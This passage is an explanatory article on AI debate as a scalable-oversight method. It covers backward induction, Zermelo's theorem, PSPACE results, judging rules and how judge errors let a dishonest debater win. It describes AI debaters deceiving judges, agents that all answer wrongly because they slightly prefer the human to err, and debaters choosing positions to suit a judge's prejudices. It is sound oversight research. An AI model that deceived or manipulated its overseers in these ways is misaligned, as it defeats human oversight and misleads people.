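# Backward induction and AI debate: whether the honest debater wins

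## Debate as a game tree and what backward induction proves about it

AI debate is a proposed method of scalable oversight, in which a weaker overseer supervises a more capable AI system. Two AI systems argue for opposite answers to a question, and a judge, either a human or a weaker model, reads the exchange and names a winner. Developers often train AI systems on human ratings of their outputs, but those ratings are of little use once the rater cannot tell a good output from a bad one. *The Oversight Game* (2025), which models human supervision of an AI agent as a game, traces this problem to a 2016 paper by Dario Amodei and colleagues. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) describes the hope that each debater can keep zooming in on a flaw in the other's argument until what remains is simple enough for a human to judge.

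The original proposal came from Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*. Their debate protocol, meaning the rules that fix who speaks when, what the debaters may say, when the debate ends and how the judge picks the winner, has five steps:

1. Both debaters see a question.
2. Each debater states an answer.
3. The debaters take turns making short statements, up to a limit.
4. The judge reads the question, the answers and the statements, and decides who wins.
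5. The reward is zero-sum. Each debater tries to maximize its own chance of winning, so one side's gain is the other's loss.

The judge needs some instruction, and Irving and colleagues suggest "The winner is the agent who said the most useful true thing." The debates are for training, so once training is over, the system can stop after step 2 and just answer the question.

Later papers vary the details of the game, but it still has two sides with opposed interests and ends in a decision. In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025), one AI answers the question and the other contests the answer. In *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026), the judge decides whether a transcript of alternating arguments proves that a proposed answer is right.

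### The tree, and the judge's place in it

A game tree represents every way a debate could go. It starts after both answers have been given, when Alice is about to speak, and has a branch for every statement she could make. Each of those branches splits into one for every reply open to Bob, and the branching continues until the protocol ends the debate. Each endpoint, or leaf, is one complete debate that could have taken place, and an actual debate follows a single path from the top of the tree to one leaf. Irving and colleagues compare this to Go, where the best opening move depends on every possible continuation, but one game between strong players is still evidence about which moves were good.

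The game tree of a debate is finite because, as *Conversation Games and a Strategic View of the Turing Test* (2025) notes for conversation games in general, the number of turns and the length of each message are both finite. The game is therefore solvable in principle, but the tree is far too large to search in practice. If each of six statements came from a menu of a million sentences, the tree would have 10³⁶ leaves. The arguments below require only that the game be solvable in principle.

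The judge in the basic protocol only labels each leaf "Alice wins" or "Bob wins", so the game has two players rather than three. Kovařík and Carey (2019), in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, recommend treating the judge this way, as a parameter that fixes the rules and payoffs of the debaters' game. Heckett and Conitzer (2025), in *Designing Rules for Choosing a Winner in a Debate*, apply this idea literally by having the judge announce in advance a table that gives each side's chance of winning for every pair of arguments the two sides might present. In their running example, two economists each cite four of 200 historical periods as evidence about minimum wages, so the table has about 65 million rows and as many columns.

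A judge can be strongly prejudiced or easily confused and still fit this model, as long as the same complete debate would always get the same verdict. A judge who had their own aims and adjusted to the debaters' tactics would be a third player, and the tree would need branches for the judge's choices.

### Somebody can force a win

In game theory, a strategy specifies what a player will do in every position where that player might have to move. A winning strategy wins whatever the opponent does. By the version of Zermelo's theorem for games without draws, every two-player game of perfect information that must end within a fixed number of moves has a winning strategy for one of the players. Perfect information means that each player knows the payoffs and every earlier move when choosing a move. Game theorists call a game determined if one player has a winning strategy.

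From every position, either Alice or Bob can force a win. The proof is by induction on the number of moves left.

If no moves remain, the debate is over. The leaf carries a verdict, and the player it names has already won.

Now suppose the claim holds for every position with at most *k* moves left, and consider a position with *k* + 1 moves left where it is Alice's turn. Each statement she could make leads to a position with at most *k* moves left, from which either she or Bob can force a win. If at least one statement leads to a position from which Alice can force a win, she can force a win now by making that statement and then following her winning plan from there. Otherwise, every statement leads to a position from which Bob can force a win, so he can force a win now by following his winning plan for whichever position she chooses. The same argument with the names exchanged covers Bob's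 turns, and repeating the step extends the claim from the leaves to the start of the debate.

Both players cannot have winning strategies at once, because if they played them against each other both would have to win.

Backward induction turns this proof into a procedure. In a debate small enough to solve by hand, Alice speaks, Bob replies and Alice closes. At each turn the speaker chooses between two statements, 1 and 2, so the game tree has eight leaves. The judge's verdicts on them, in order, are A, B, B, A, B, B, A, A, where A means that Alice wins.

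| Alice opens with | Bob replies with | Verdict if Alice closes with 1 | Verdict if Alice closes with 2 | Result once Alice closes well |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | A | B | A |
| 1 | 2 | B | A | A |
| 2 | 1 | B | B | B |
| 2 | 2 | A | A | A |

Backward induction starts with Alice's last statement. In the top row she can win by closing with 1, and in the next row by closing with 2. Both closings lose in the third row, and both win in the bottom row. These results fill the last column.

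The turn before that is Bob's. If Alice opened with 1, he loses, because both of his replies lead to a win for her. If she opened with 2, he can win by replying with 1.

At the top of the tree, Alice should therefore open with 1. The rest of her winning strategy is to close with whichever number Bob says.

Counting verdicts would not have found this, because each opening has two A leaves and two B leaves beneath it. If both sides spoke at random, the two openings would do equally well. The difference comes from who gets to choose at which point. If the judge reversed the verdict on 1-1-1 or on 1-2-2, Bob would have the winning strategy. Reversing any one of the other six verdicts would not change who wins.

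The backward induction is identical whichever debater is honest, because the tree doesn't record who is. If Alice is defending the correct answer, four of the eight verdicts are mistakes, but best play still leads to the correct answer. If Bob is defending it, the other four verdicts are the mistakes, and best play leads to the wrong answer.

### What the proof uses

Each condition of the theorem does a specific job in the proof:

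- There are two players. "If Alice cannot force a win, Bob can" makes sense only when there is a single opponent to collect what she cannot hold.
- The debaters take turns. Strict alternation is more than the proof requires, since Alice could speak three times running, but at each position exactly one debater must be choosing.
- Information is perfect. Bob's plan in the second case is to hear Alice's statement and then respond to it, and he has to know how the judge would rule on what follows. The judge's own ignorance does no harm, because the judge is not a player.
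- There is a limit on length. The induction starts from debates that have ended, so debates with no time limit need a separate treatment.
- Each leaf has a fixed verdict. If the judge might rule either way on the same transcript, "Alice wins here" has no definite meaning.

The theorem does not require the number of possible statements to be finite. Either some statement leads to a position that Alice can win from or none does, whether she has two options or infinitely many. Apt and Simon (2021) prove the theorem in this generality in *Well-Founded Extensive Games with Perfect Information*, for any win-or-lose game in which every line of play eventually ends. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic and Games* likewise lets players choose from an arbitrary set of moves and reports that every game of finite length is determined. Applying the theorem to debate therefore does not require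 a list of everything a debater could say.

### Judges who are partly random

The fixed verdict looks like the least realistic condition, since a tired judge and a fresh one may disagree about the same transcript. We can easily relax it by replacing the verdict on each leaf with the probability that the judge would rule for Alice after that debate. Alice wants this probability to be high and Bob wants it to be low, so the game remains zero-sum.

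Backward induction then works as before, with numbers in place of labels. A position where Alice speaks is worth the largest of the numbers one step below it, and a position where Bob speaks is worth the smallest. Suppose the eight leaves have the values 0.9, 0.2, 0.4, 0.7, 0.1, 0.3, 0.8 and 0.6. Alice's last choice gives 0.9, 0.7, 0.3 and 0.8 in the four rows of the table. Bob picks the smaller number available to him, which leaves 0.7 after the first opening and 0.3 after the second. Alice therefore opens with 1, and the value of the game is 0.7. Whatever the other does, Alice has a plan that gives her at least a 70% chance of winning, and Bob has a plan that holds her to at most 70%.

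The game tree can also include a judge who interrupts with questions. Kovařík and Carey model such a judge as a "chance" player with a fixed strategy, like dice in a board game. The value of a position where the judge is about to ask a question is the average value of the positions that the possible questions lead to, weighted by how likely each question is.

Payoffs that are probabilities can take infinitely many values, and a debater who can also choose among infinitely many statements may have no best move. Apt and Simon give the example of a player who proposes how to split a good and may claim any share strictly between 0 and 100%. There is always a slightly larger share the player could have claimed. A debate with a word limit doesn't have this problem because it has finitely many possible statements.

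### Determinacy as a swap of quantifiers

The theorem can also be stated using "there is" and "for every". Irving and colleagues write a two-statement debate as ∃x ∀y H(x, y) = 1, where x is Alice's statement, y is Bob's, and H is the judge, which returns 1 if Alice wins and 0 if Bob wins. The formula means that Alice can make a statement that wins whatever Bob replies. If it is false, Bob has a winning reply to every statement Alice can make, so he has a winning strategy. Longer debates add more alternations, and negating the formula swaps "there is" and "for every" throughout, so the negation always means that the other side has a winning strategy.

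The more surprising form of determinacy concerns whole plans. If every plan Bob could adopt loses to some plan of Alice's, then a single plan of Alice's beats all of Bob's. Suppose no single plan did. Alice would then have no winning strategy, so by the theorem Bob would have one, and no plan of Alice's could beat it. That contradicts the assumption that each of Bob's plans loses to some plan of hers. So if Alice could always win by knowing Bob's plan in advance, she can also win without knowing it, provided she plays perfectly.

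The swap is invalid for games in general. In Matching Pennies, one player wins if two coins match and the other wins if they differ. When the players reveal their coins simultaneously, each choice loses to some choice by the opponent. Apt and Simon (2022), in *A tutorial for computer scientists on finite extensive games with perfect information*, also describe a version in which the players move in turn, where the second player can always win by looking at the first coin.

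### Why an irrational opponent does not matter

Backward induction has a mixed reputation as a description of how people play, and the best-known problem case is the centipede game. Two players take turns either taking the larger share of a pot, which ends the game, or passing, which lets the pot grow. Backward induction from the last turn implies that the first player should take the money immediately. Experimental subjects tend to pass for several rounds, and both often end up with more money as a result. The argument for taking immediately assumes that each player believes the other is rational, believes that the other believes the same in return, and so on. If the opponent has just passed, which the theory rules out, it is hard to see why a player should keep holding these beliefs.

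Alice needs no beliefs about Bob to win the eight-leaf debate. She repeats whichever statement he makes, and wins however well or badly he plays. Apt and Simon show that in any win-or-lose game, a winning strategy paired with any strategy for the loser is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither player could do better by changing strategy alone.

One can also measure how much reasoning about the opponent a game requires. A strategy is weakly dominated if some other strategy never does worse against any opposing plan and does better against at least one. The measure is the number of rounds it takes to settle the game when each round deletes all weakly dominated strategies from those that remain. Every round after the first assumes that the other player has done the same deleting. The 2022 tutorial by Apt and Simon proves that a game with two outcomes is settled after one round, so it needs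 no such assumption. Ewerhart (2000), in *Chess-like games are dominance solvable in at most two steps*, shows that at most two rounds are needed if draws are allowed. According to *Iterated Elimination of Weakly Dominated Strategies in Well-Founded Games* (2023), a finite zero-sum game with *n* outcomes needs at most *n* − 1 rounds, while an infinite version of the centipede game needs infinitely many.

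If the judge's probabilities take many different values, the debate has many possible outcomes and could take many rounds to solve by deletion. Alice's plan still guarantees her at least a 0.7 chance of winning whatever Bob does, and his mistakes can only raise it. She might do better against a weak opponent by setting traps, but that relies on his weakness and gives up the guarantee.

This protection holds only for two players with exactly opposed aims. *Rational Alignments of Superintelligences via Debates* (Sornwanee, 2026) works out what backward induction predicts without that condition. *n* AI agents who know the truth choose between two answers in turn, each hearing the earlier choices, and then present evidence. The human picks the better-supported answer, then randomly picks one of the agents who gave it. Every agent mainly wants to be picked. Suppose the agents also very slightly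 prefer the human to be wrong, and the truth is very slightly easier to support. Then every agent gives the correct answer if *n* is even and the wrong answer if *n* is odd.

With an even number of agents, the two camps can tie, and the truth's slight advantage in evidence breaks the tie. Ties are impossible with an odd number, so that advantage has no effect and the agents' slight malice decides the outcome. Adding a third debater to a panel of two therefore changes it from fully truthful to fully deceptive. The prediction also depends on each agent expecting later agents to reason the same way, a belief that a winning strategy does not require.

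### What Zermelo proved

The theorem is named after Ernst Zermelo, a German mathematician who published a paper on chess in 1913. Schwalbe and Walker (1997), in *Zermelo and the Early History of Game Theory*, translated the paper and found that it did not use backward induction, although textbooks often credit him with inventing the method there. He could not easily have used it, because he considered chess without any rule to stop endless play, so a game might have no last move to reason back from.

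Zermelo wanted to define a winning position mathematically, without appeal to "subjective-psychological notions" such as a perfect player. He also wanted to know how long a forced win can take. His definition yields the familiar result that from any position, White can force a win, Black can force a win, or both can force at least a draw. He argued that a forced win never takes more moves than there are positions in the game, because in a longer win some position would occur twice, and White could have played at the first occurrence what White played at the second.

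Dénes Kőnig pointed out in 1927 that this argument assumes, without proof, that Black would also respond in the same way both times. He also proved John von Neumann's conjecture that, even with infinitely many positions, a player in a winning position can force the win within some fixed number of moves if each position allows only finitely many next moves. László Kalmár removed that condition about a year later and repaired Zermelo's original argument by showing that a player who can win can do so without repeating a position. Schwalbe and Walker regard Kalmár's statement of the result now named after Zermelo as clear and concise. They found no proof by backward induction earlier than von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's 1944 book.

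Zermelo ends his paper by leaving open whether the starting position in chess is already a win for one of the players. His theorem establishes that the position has a definite result, but not what that result is. Similarly, one of the two debaters can force a win from the start of a debate, but showing that it is the honest one takes a further argument about the judge and the question.

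## The view that best play favours the honest debater

Irving and colleagues rest that further argument on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie." They regard this as an empirical claim, which may hold for some judges and questions but not others. Where it holds, the honest debater has the winning strategy. Backward induction then extends to the earlier step in which the debaters choose their answers. A false answer leads to a position that a good opponent can beat, so a debater who cares only about winning will choose the true one.

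Both debaters may give the same answer, because the protocol does not assign either of them to the false side. Irving and colleagues hope that in every Nash equilibrium both try to tell the truth as convincingly as they can.

### Why lying should be harder

Irving and colleagues illustrate the claim with a photograph that the debaters can see and the judge can't. The debaters may say anything about it, true or false, and each may also reveal one genuine pixel. Alice truthfully says that the photograph shows a cat, draws a small rectangle, and says that its center is the cat's green eye. Bob is arguing for a dog, so he can't agree and says the green is a blade of grass. Alice replies that grass would also show green at the top or bottom of the rectangle, and Bob has to explain that too. Eventually they disagree about a single pixel, and Alice reveals it.

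Alice can take every detail she needs from the photograph, and the details fit together because they come from one scene. Bob has to make his up, and each invention gives Alice something new to attack. She also needs to expose a flaw in only one of his arguments, because this game, unlike competitive debate, doesn't penalise a debater for leaving the others unanswered.

Judges may find this rule unnatural. If Bob makes one moving point and one weak one, and Alice shows that the weak one is misleading, a judge may still believe the moving one. Irving and colleagues would therefore state the rule explicitly in the judge's instructions. When a case rests on many pieces of weak evidence, they suggest that the debaters state how confident they are in each piece, so that an opponent can attack a weak piece only if the debater overstated it.

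### One debate as evidence about the whole tree

Suppose a user asks where to go on vacation. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice objects that the user's passport won't arrive in time for Bali. Bob answers that an expedited passport takes only two weeks, Alice has no reply, and Bob wins. A judge who had forgotten about passports could have felt sure as soon as Bob said Bali, but the debate continues until one side no longer expects to change the judge's mind.

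The debaters never mentioned the beaches or Alaska's pleasant summers. Alice could not have switched to Hawaii halfway through without conceding that Bali beats Alaska. A complete proof that Bob can force a win would have to cover everything Alice might have said. If each debater makes three statements and has a million sentences to choose from each time, the proof would have to cover 10¹⁸ debates, of which the judge sees one.

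The judge can still learn something about the objections Alice didn't raise, because she chose the one she thought most likely to win. She could have complained about the heat or the jet lag instead. Her objection failed, so if she is good at predicting which ones will succeed, the others would probably have failed too. According to *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019), a paper on the human side of debate, the inference depends on this predictive skill. Debaters who can't tell which lines of argument will win will miss important arguments, and their answers will get worse. The paper expresses the hope that even then, misleading the judge is a losing strategy if the two sides are about equally good.

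### From a judge alone to PSPACE

Irving and colleagues replace the human judge with a polynomial-time algorithm to measure how much a judge gains from the debaters. The running time of such an algorithm grows no faster than a fixed power of the length of the question. The debaters have unlimited computing power.

Without debaters, the judge can answer the questions in P, the class of questions that a polynomial-time algorithm can answer. Irving and colleagues compare this to supervised learning, where a model learns to reproduce answers a human already has.

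With one debater who makes one statement, the judge can answer the questions in NP. Suppose a delivery company asks whether any route through its 1,000 stops is shorter than 5,000 kilometers. Finding such a route may take an enormous search, but if the debater, Alice, produces one, the judge only has to add up the distances. The answer is yes if ∃x H(q, x) = 1, where q is the question, x is the route and H is the judge. This is analogous to reinforcement learning, where the human can't do the task but can recognize success.

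With a reply from Bob, the judge can handle questions of the form ∃x ∀y H(q, x, y) = 1. Suppose the company asks whether its shortest route uses a certain bridge. The judge can't decide this from a single route, because the judge can't tell whether a shorter one exists. But if Alice presents a route over the bridge and says it is the shortest, Bob can refute her by presenting a shorter one, and the judge only has to compare the two total lengths. If no shorter route exists, Alice is right.

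Each further turn lets the judge answer questions one level higher in the polynomial hierarchy. If the number of turns can grow polynomially with the length of the question, the judge can answer any question in PSPACE, the class of problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory and no limit on time. Complexity theorists generally believe that PSPACE is much larger than NP. PSPACE includes perfect play in Go with a limit on the number of turns, and a debate about a Go position could itself be a game of Go. Two strong players who disagree about who is winning play the position out, and an amateur checks the rules and counts the score.

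Irving and colleagues proved that for every problem in PSPACE, some polynomial-time judge makes debate truth-promoting, meaning that best play always yields the correct answer. The number of statements in the debate is also polynomial. Their proof takes two sentences because it uses the standard result that every PSPACE problem has an equivalent formula with alternating "there is" and "for every". *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) sketches a more direct proof that shows what the debaters would say.

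If a computer can solve a problem with *m* bits of memory, it must finish within 2^*m* steps, because the memory has only 2^*m* possible states and returning to an earlier one would make the computer loop forever. Alice claims that it finishes with the answer "yes". She states the contents of the memory at the halfway point, which splits her claim into two: that the starting state leads to this midpoint, and that the midpoint leads to "yes". Bob chooses one of the two to dispute. Alice states the midpoint of that half, and they continue in the same way. After *m* rounds they are arguing about a single step, which the judge checks by applying the computer's rules once.

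If Alice's original claim is true, she can always state the true midpoint, so Bob can only pick a true half. If the original claim is false, at least one half is false whatever midpoint she states, and Bob can pick that half. Either way, the honest debater has a winning strategy. When *m* is 100, the debate takes 100 rounds, even though the computation may run for about 10³⁰ steps.

Backward induction also shows that debate with such a judge can't solve problems outside PSPACE. A computer can work through the game tree one branch at a time, storing only the current path and the best result so far at each level. This may take exponential time, but it needs only polynomial memory.

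*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* traces the idea of all-powerful debaters before a polynomial-time judge to 1981 work by Chandra and colleagues on alternating Turing machines, idealized computers that switch between "there is" and "for every". Irving and colleagues later proposed using this kind of game to train AI systems.

### What the theorem assumes

The theorem assumes an infallible judge, which the designer chooses to fit the problem. Human judges make mistakes, so the theorem doesn't establish that debate in front of a human promotes truth.

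It also assumes that the debaters can compute whatever they need, such as the state of a computer's memory after 2⁹⁹ steps. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* describes later protocols that require much less computation. If a task splits into steps that humans can judge, the honest debater can provably win with little more computation than the task takes, even if the liar uses far more.

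The theorem can also fail when the computation involves randomness. If the computation simulates something noisy, such as the weather, a dishonest Alice could choose the noise so that every step looks plausible but the final result is wildly improbable. Checking a single step would not reveal her dishonesty. The theorem holds if the random numbers are fixed in advance, but Irving and colleagues think real systems probably couldn't learn to play the resulting game.

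Irving and colleagues describe their complexity results as "analogies only", and when they announced the proposal, they said they had no guarantee of reaching best play or correct statements. They still find the results encouraging, which suggest to them that human supervision need not, in principle, limit what an AI system can safely do, and that the limits could instead lie in the models and in developers' ability to train them.

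The theorem also covers only who wins. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026) point out in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* that a debater can win honestly and still choose which true claims to present and how to frame them, which lets it influence what else the judge believes.

### Counting the primes up to 16

Irving and colleagues apply the halving method to counting prime numbers. For example, suppose Alice says there are seven primes up to 16, when there are six: 2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13. She has to divide her count between the lower and upper halves of the range, and the two parts have to add up to seven. Bob then chooses which half to dispute.

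| Range in dispute | Alice's count | How Alice divides it | True counts | Bob disputes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–16 | 7 | 4 in 1–8, 3 in 9–16 | 4 and 2 | 9–16 |
| 9–16 | 3 | 1 in 9–12, 2 in 13–16 | 1 and 1 | 13–16 |
| 13–16 | 2 | 1 in 13–14, 1 in 15–16 | 1 and 0 | 15–16 |
| 15–16 | 1 | 15 is prime, 16 is not | 0 and 0 | 15 |

The judge tests 15, finds that it is 3 × 5, and rules for Bob.

Alice could have put the extra prime elsewhere, but she would still have had to make another false claim, because if a total is wrong and the two parts add up to it, at least one part is wrong. If she had overstated one half by two and understated the other by one, Bob would have had two false claims to choose from. If she had given the correct total, six, she could have given true counts at every step, and Bob would have had no winning reply.

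Each doubling of the range adds one round. For a count of the primes up to 2⁶⁴ (about 18 billion billion), the judge checks 64 additions and tests whether one number is prime. The debaters do the hard part, since Bob has to know the true count in each half to tell which claimed count is wrong.

Irving and colleagues note that the procedure works perfectly when a simple operation like addition combines the parts, but it may not give the right result when a judge has to weigh different kinds of evidence against each other.

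### Claims that nobody disputes

In the debate about 16 numbers, the judge checked four additions and tested one number. That was enough to catch Alice in a false claim, but it is less obvious why it should be enough when she is honest. Suppose she says six, Bob disputes the same ranges, and she ends up claiming that 15 is not prime. The judge confirms this and rules for her, even though the other 15 numbers remain untested and the judge's own checks don't rule out a total of five or eight. The verdict makes sense only because Bob could have disputed any range, and if one of the counts he let pass had been wrong, he should have disputed that one.

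The judge therefore has to treat an undisputed claim as conceded. In the photograph game, Alice can say what colour a pixel is. Bob could use his one pixel to expose a lie, so if he doesn't, he concedes that she is right.

Irving and colleagues give a harder case, a proof thousands of pages long in mathematics that the judge has never studied. Alice claims that a certain lemma is the first mistake. The debaters narrow the dispute to four statements about "functors" and "adjoints", the fourth of which follows from the first three. Both accept the first three, but Alice rejects the fourth. A judge who doesn't know what a functor is can still see that the fourth follows, and rule for Bob. Alice can't switch to rejecting one of the first three, because she committed at the start to where the first mistake was. Irving and colleagues expect this example to leave readers uneasy, and ask whether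 people are good at checking statements full of words they don't understand.

In *How should AI debate be judged?*, Abram Demski (abramdemski, 2020) argued that debate would not work if the judge simply sided with whoever seemed more likely to be right. Suppose a judge who can add only two numbers has to rule on the sum of a long list. The debaters are supposed to halve the list repeatedly, as with the primes. A judge who believes only what the debate has shown cannot establish the total, because the transcript contains only unproved claims about parts of the list and a few sums small enough to check.

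A judge who trusts the debaters does no better. If the debater who answers first usually chooses the correct answer, the judge will believe whatever that debater says and suspect the second of lying. Even catching the first debater in an error might not change the judge's mind, since the error might not affect the total.

In both cases the debaters have no reason to break the sum down. Demski wrote a parody in which the first AI announces that the sum is 92 and refuses to explain. The second says it is 91, the sum of 50 and 41. The first calls this a lie, won't say which part is wrong, and wins, because the judge expects the first speaker to be honest. Demski also considered stricter rules. Accepting every statement that nobody refutes rewards whoever speaks last, and punishing the first demonstrable falsehood encourages debaters to say as little as possible.

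Paul Christiano, one of the three original proposers of debate, replied with a rule that ties the judge's trust to the number of steps left:

- With no steps left, the judge makes a best guess from what the debaters have said.
- With *N* + 1 steps left and no claim in dispute, the judge assumes that each debater could have defended each claim in a debate of *N* steps.

Under the rules OpenAI used in 2019, if the debaters dispute a claim, they spend the remaining steps on that claim alone, and the result decides the whole debate.

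Backward induction also applies to what the judge may believe. Suppose the list in Demski's example is 23, 27, 18 and 23. With no steps left, the judge can check a claimed sum for either pair by adding the two numbers. With one step left, a debater claims that the total is 91, the sum of 50 and 41, and the opponent disputes neither part. If either part had been wrong, the opponent could have disputed it and won in the remaining step. The judge therefore accepts both parts and checks that they add up to 91. With two steps left, the judge can trust undisputed sums of four numbers, and so can rule on a list of eight.

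Under the same rule, a debater who justifies their answer beats one who neither justifies their own nor disputes the other's reasons. Demski also worried that some circular arguments would be too long for a debate to expose. Christiano replied that a judge with no steps left should stay very uncertain about any claim that isn't self-evident, and that this uncertainty carries back to all the claims that depend on that one.

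OpenAI had already given human judges a version of this rule in 2019, as Barnes, Christiano and colleagues describe in *Writeup*. If a debate ended before using all its steps, the judge had to assume that any objection a debater had conceded would probably have held up under further debate. The judge also had to assume that the debaters had not passed over any obvious and convincing objection.

Christiano's rule is safe for sums, because a false sum always contains a false part that the opponent can expose. On other questions, a false claim might be defensible. Christiano acknowledged that the assumption fails early in training, when debaters don't dispute false claims. Even after training, the judge knows only that neither debater expects to gain much by disputing a claim. Christiano said that how much a judge may conclude from that is "basically the open research question".

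Vanessa Kosoy suggested a more modest case for debate in the same discussion, and Demski found it more convincing. The AI systems would argue only about answers they could fully explain to the judge. They would still find arguments people had missed and expose misleading ones. A judge who understands the whole argument doesn't need Christiano's rule, but this version excludes the vast trees that make the PSPACE theorem impressive. Christiano replied that he mostly cared about the ambitious version.

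### How little the judge has to read

Brown-Cohen and colleagues have the judge rely on unchecked claims almost as much as possible. They define a problem's debate query complexity as the fewest bits the judge must read, from the question and transcript together, for the honest debater to be able to force the correct verdict.

A method called cross-examination keeps this number low. Suppose a circuit of simple logic gates, each combining two bits into one, can compute the answer. Alice writes down the output of every gate. Bob then either accepts her work or points to one gate whose output doesn't follow from its inputs. The judge reads Bob's choice and Alice's values for that gate and its two inputs, then checks that one operation. If the correct answer goes against Alice, either she has made a mistake at some gate or her output for the final gate shows that she loses, and Bob can point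 to that gate. If the correct answer favours Alice and she has filled in every gate correctly, Bob has nothing to point to.

Identifying one gate among a million takes 20 bits, so the judge reads 23 bits in total and accepts nearly everything else without reading it. Doubling the circuit's size adds one bit.

The circuit can also represent the judge's work. After a long debate about a PSPACE problem, Alice writes out the computation the judge would have used to reach a verdict, and Bob points to one step. Brown-Cohen and colleagues use this to prove that debates in which the judge reads only a logarithmic number of bits can decide exactly the problems in PSPACE/poly, which is PSPACE with a polynomial amount of advice for each question length.

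A judge can't do much better than that. If a judge reads *b* bits, choosing each one based on the bits already read, there are fewer than 2^*b* places the judge could ever read. So if all *n* bits of the question can affect the answer, *b* must be at least about log₂ *n*. Letting the judge choose places at random and be wrong up to a third of the time lowers this minimum by at most three bits.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues conclude that the judge needs to read only around 20 bits for a million-bit question. That is the minimum, since the number their method needs depends on the size of the judge's circuit. If the circuit has a trillion gates, the judge still reads only 43 bits.

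Condon, Feigenbaum and colleagues (1995) had already proved a similar result in *Probabilistically Checkable Debate Systems and Nonapproximability of PSPACE-Hard Functions*. They imagined a voter who is too busy to hear more than a few bits of a debate between two candidates. They showed that, for any problem in PSPACE, the right debate format lets this voter identify the winner with high probability from a fixed number of randomly chosen bits, however long the question is. That number doesn't include bits read from the question. Brown-Cohen and colleagues count those bits too, so their number has to grow with the question's length.

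Debate query complexity leaves out most of the work in a debate. It excludes the length of the transcript, although Alice has to write out every gate, and it assumes that both debaters have unlimited computing power and complete knowledge of the judge's circuit. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open what happens when the debaters have limited computing power, when the judge is a language model whose workings they can't exploit, and when the verdict depends on human values. They also leave open whether debates between real language models would need so few checks. Because so few bits decide the debate, a judge who misreads one can give the win to the wrong side.

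## The view that the judge decides whether honesty wins

The PSPACE theorem requires a judge designed to fit the problem, but backward induction works with any judge. It shows that one debater can force a win, and the verdicts at the leaves determine which one. Suppose the judge always rules for Alice because her name comes first in the alphabet. The debate is still a finite game of perfect information, and Alice has a winning strategy whether or not she is honest.

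In the eight-leaf debate, Alice won by opening with 1 and then repeating Bob's number, but if the judge's verdict on 1-2-2 changes from A to B, Bob can always win. If Alice opens with 1, Bob replies with 2 and wins whatever she plays next. If she opens with 2, he replies with 1 and again wins either way. If Alice was defending the correct answer, best play now leads to the wrong one.

Alice still wins if all eight of the original verdicts are reversed. The verdicts become B, A, A, B, A, A, B, B, and she wins by opening with 1 and closing with whichever number Bob didn't choose.

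The number of mistakes the judge makes is therefore a poor guide to who wins. Under the original verdicts, Alice's winning plan can end at only two of the eight leaves, 1-1-1 and 1-2-2. If she is honest, she wins even if the judge is wrong about the other six. If Bob is honest, wrong verdicts on those two leaves are enough to beat him, even if the judge is right about the rest. To win, the honest debater needs a plan under which the judge is right about every leaf the opponent could steer to.

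### When a debate promotes truth

Kovařík and Carey give a general definition of success. In their model, chance picks a world, meaning everything about reality that might bear on the question, and both debaters see it. They choose their answers at the same time and then take turns arguing. When the debate ends, the judge can run one experiment, such as checking a single fact, and the rules convert the transcript and the result into a payoff for each debater. The outcome is the answer of the debater with the higher payoff, and the debate's error is the distance between that outcome and the truth. For a yes-or-no question, the error could be 0 or 1. For a question about which restaurant to visit, it could be how dissatisfied the user would be with the recommended restaurant.

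Once the debaters have answered, the rest of the debate is a zero-sum game of perfect information, so each pair of answers has a value. Debaters who know these values can choose their answers without thinking about individual arguments. Suppose the correct answer is "yes", and best play gives the "yes" side a 70% chance of winning against "no". If both debaters give the same answer, each has a 50% chance. Against an opponent who says "yes", a debater wins 50% of the time by saying "yes" and 30% by saying "no". Against an opponent who says "no", the figures are 70% and 50%. "Yes" is better either way, so both debaters say it, and the outcome is always correct.

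So honesty can win even with an unreliable judge. The judge in the example would get three in ten contested debates wrong, but at equilibrium nobody contests the answer. Any accuracy above 50% would have been enough, but accuracy below 50% would make both debaters lie.

With three or more answers, a debate can also fail because the judge's preferences run in a circle. Suppose Alaska tends to beat Bali, Bali tends to beat Hawaii, and Hawaii tends to beat Alaska, all by the same margin. Each answer tends to lose to one of the others, so both debaters pick at random, and the best destination wins a third of the time.

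Kovařík and Carey call a debate truth-promoting if every Nash equilibrium produces an outcome with zero error in every world that could occur. They also define weaker versions, which allow an error of up to some ε or limit only the average error across worlds. If the judge decides by tossing a coin, honesty is an optimal strategy, but so is lying, so some equilibria are dishonest and the debate isn't truth-promoting. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* uses a similar standard, under which every equilibrium must give correct answers to almost all questions from a given distribution.

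Some evidence suggests that AI debaters choose their positions to suit the judge. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025) gave language models a description of the judge, such as a vindictive person inclined toward vigilante justice. The models tended to choose positions that suited the judge over positions that matched their prior beliefs. The study used subjective and moral questions, where the honest answer is harder to identify. Debaters would have the same incentive on a factual question if the judge's prejudices could decide the verdict.

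### How wrong verdicts spread up the tree

Eight leaves are easy to check, but real debates have far more. Suppose a dishonest debater has ten possible replies at each of three turns, and the honest debater has only one sound answer to each. The honest debater's plan can then end at any of 1,000 leaves. If the judge has a 0.1% chance of being wrong at each leaf, independently of the others, the chance of at least one wrong verdict is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%. A dishonest debater who plays optimally can win if even one of these verdicts is wrong, by choosing the replies that lead to that leaf.

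Bringing that 63% down to 1% would require a judge who is wrong at only about one leaf in 100,000. If the dishonest debater chose from a million sentences at each turn, the plan would have 10¹⁸ leaves, and no human judge is nearly accurate enough for that.

The analysis changes if the honest debater has alternatives. Suppose each side has two choices at every turn, both of the honest debater's choices are always sound, and the dishonest debater speaks last. Let *p* be the chance that the judge is wrong at any one leaf.

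- At the last turn, the dishonest debater can win if the judge is wrong at either of two leaves. The chance of this is 1 − (1 − *p*)², or 2*p* − *p*².
- At the turn before, the honest debater chooses between two such positions, and loses only if both are bad. The chance of this is (2*p* − *p*²)².

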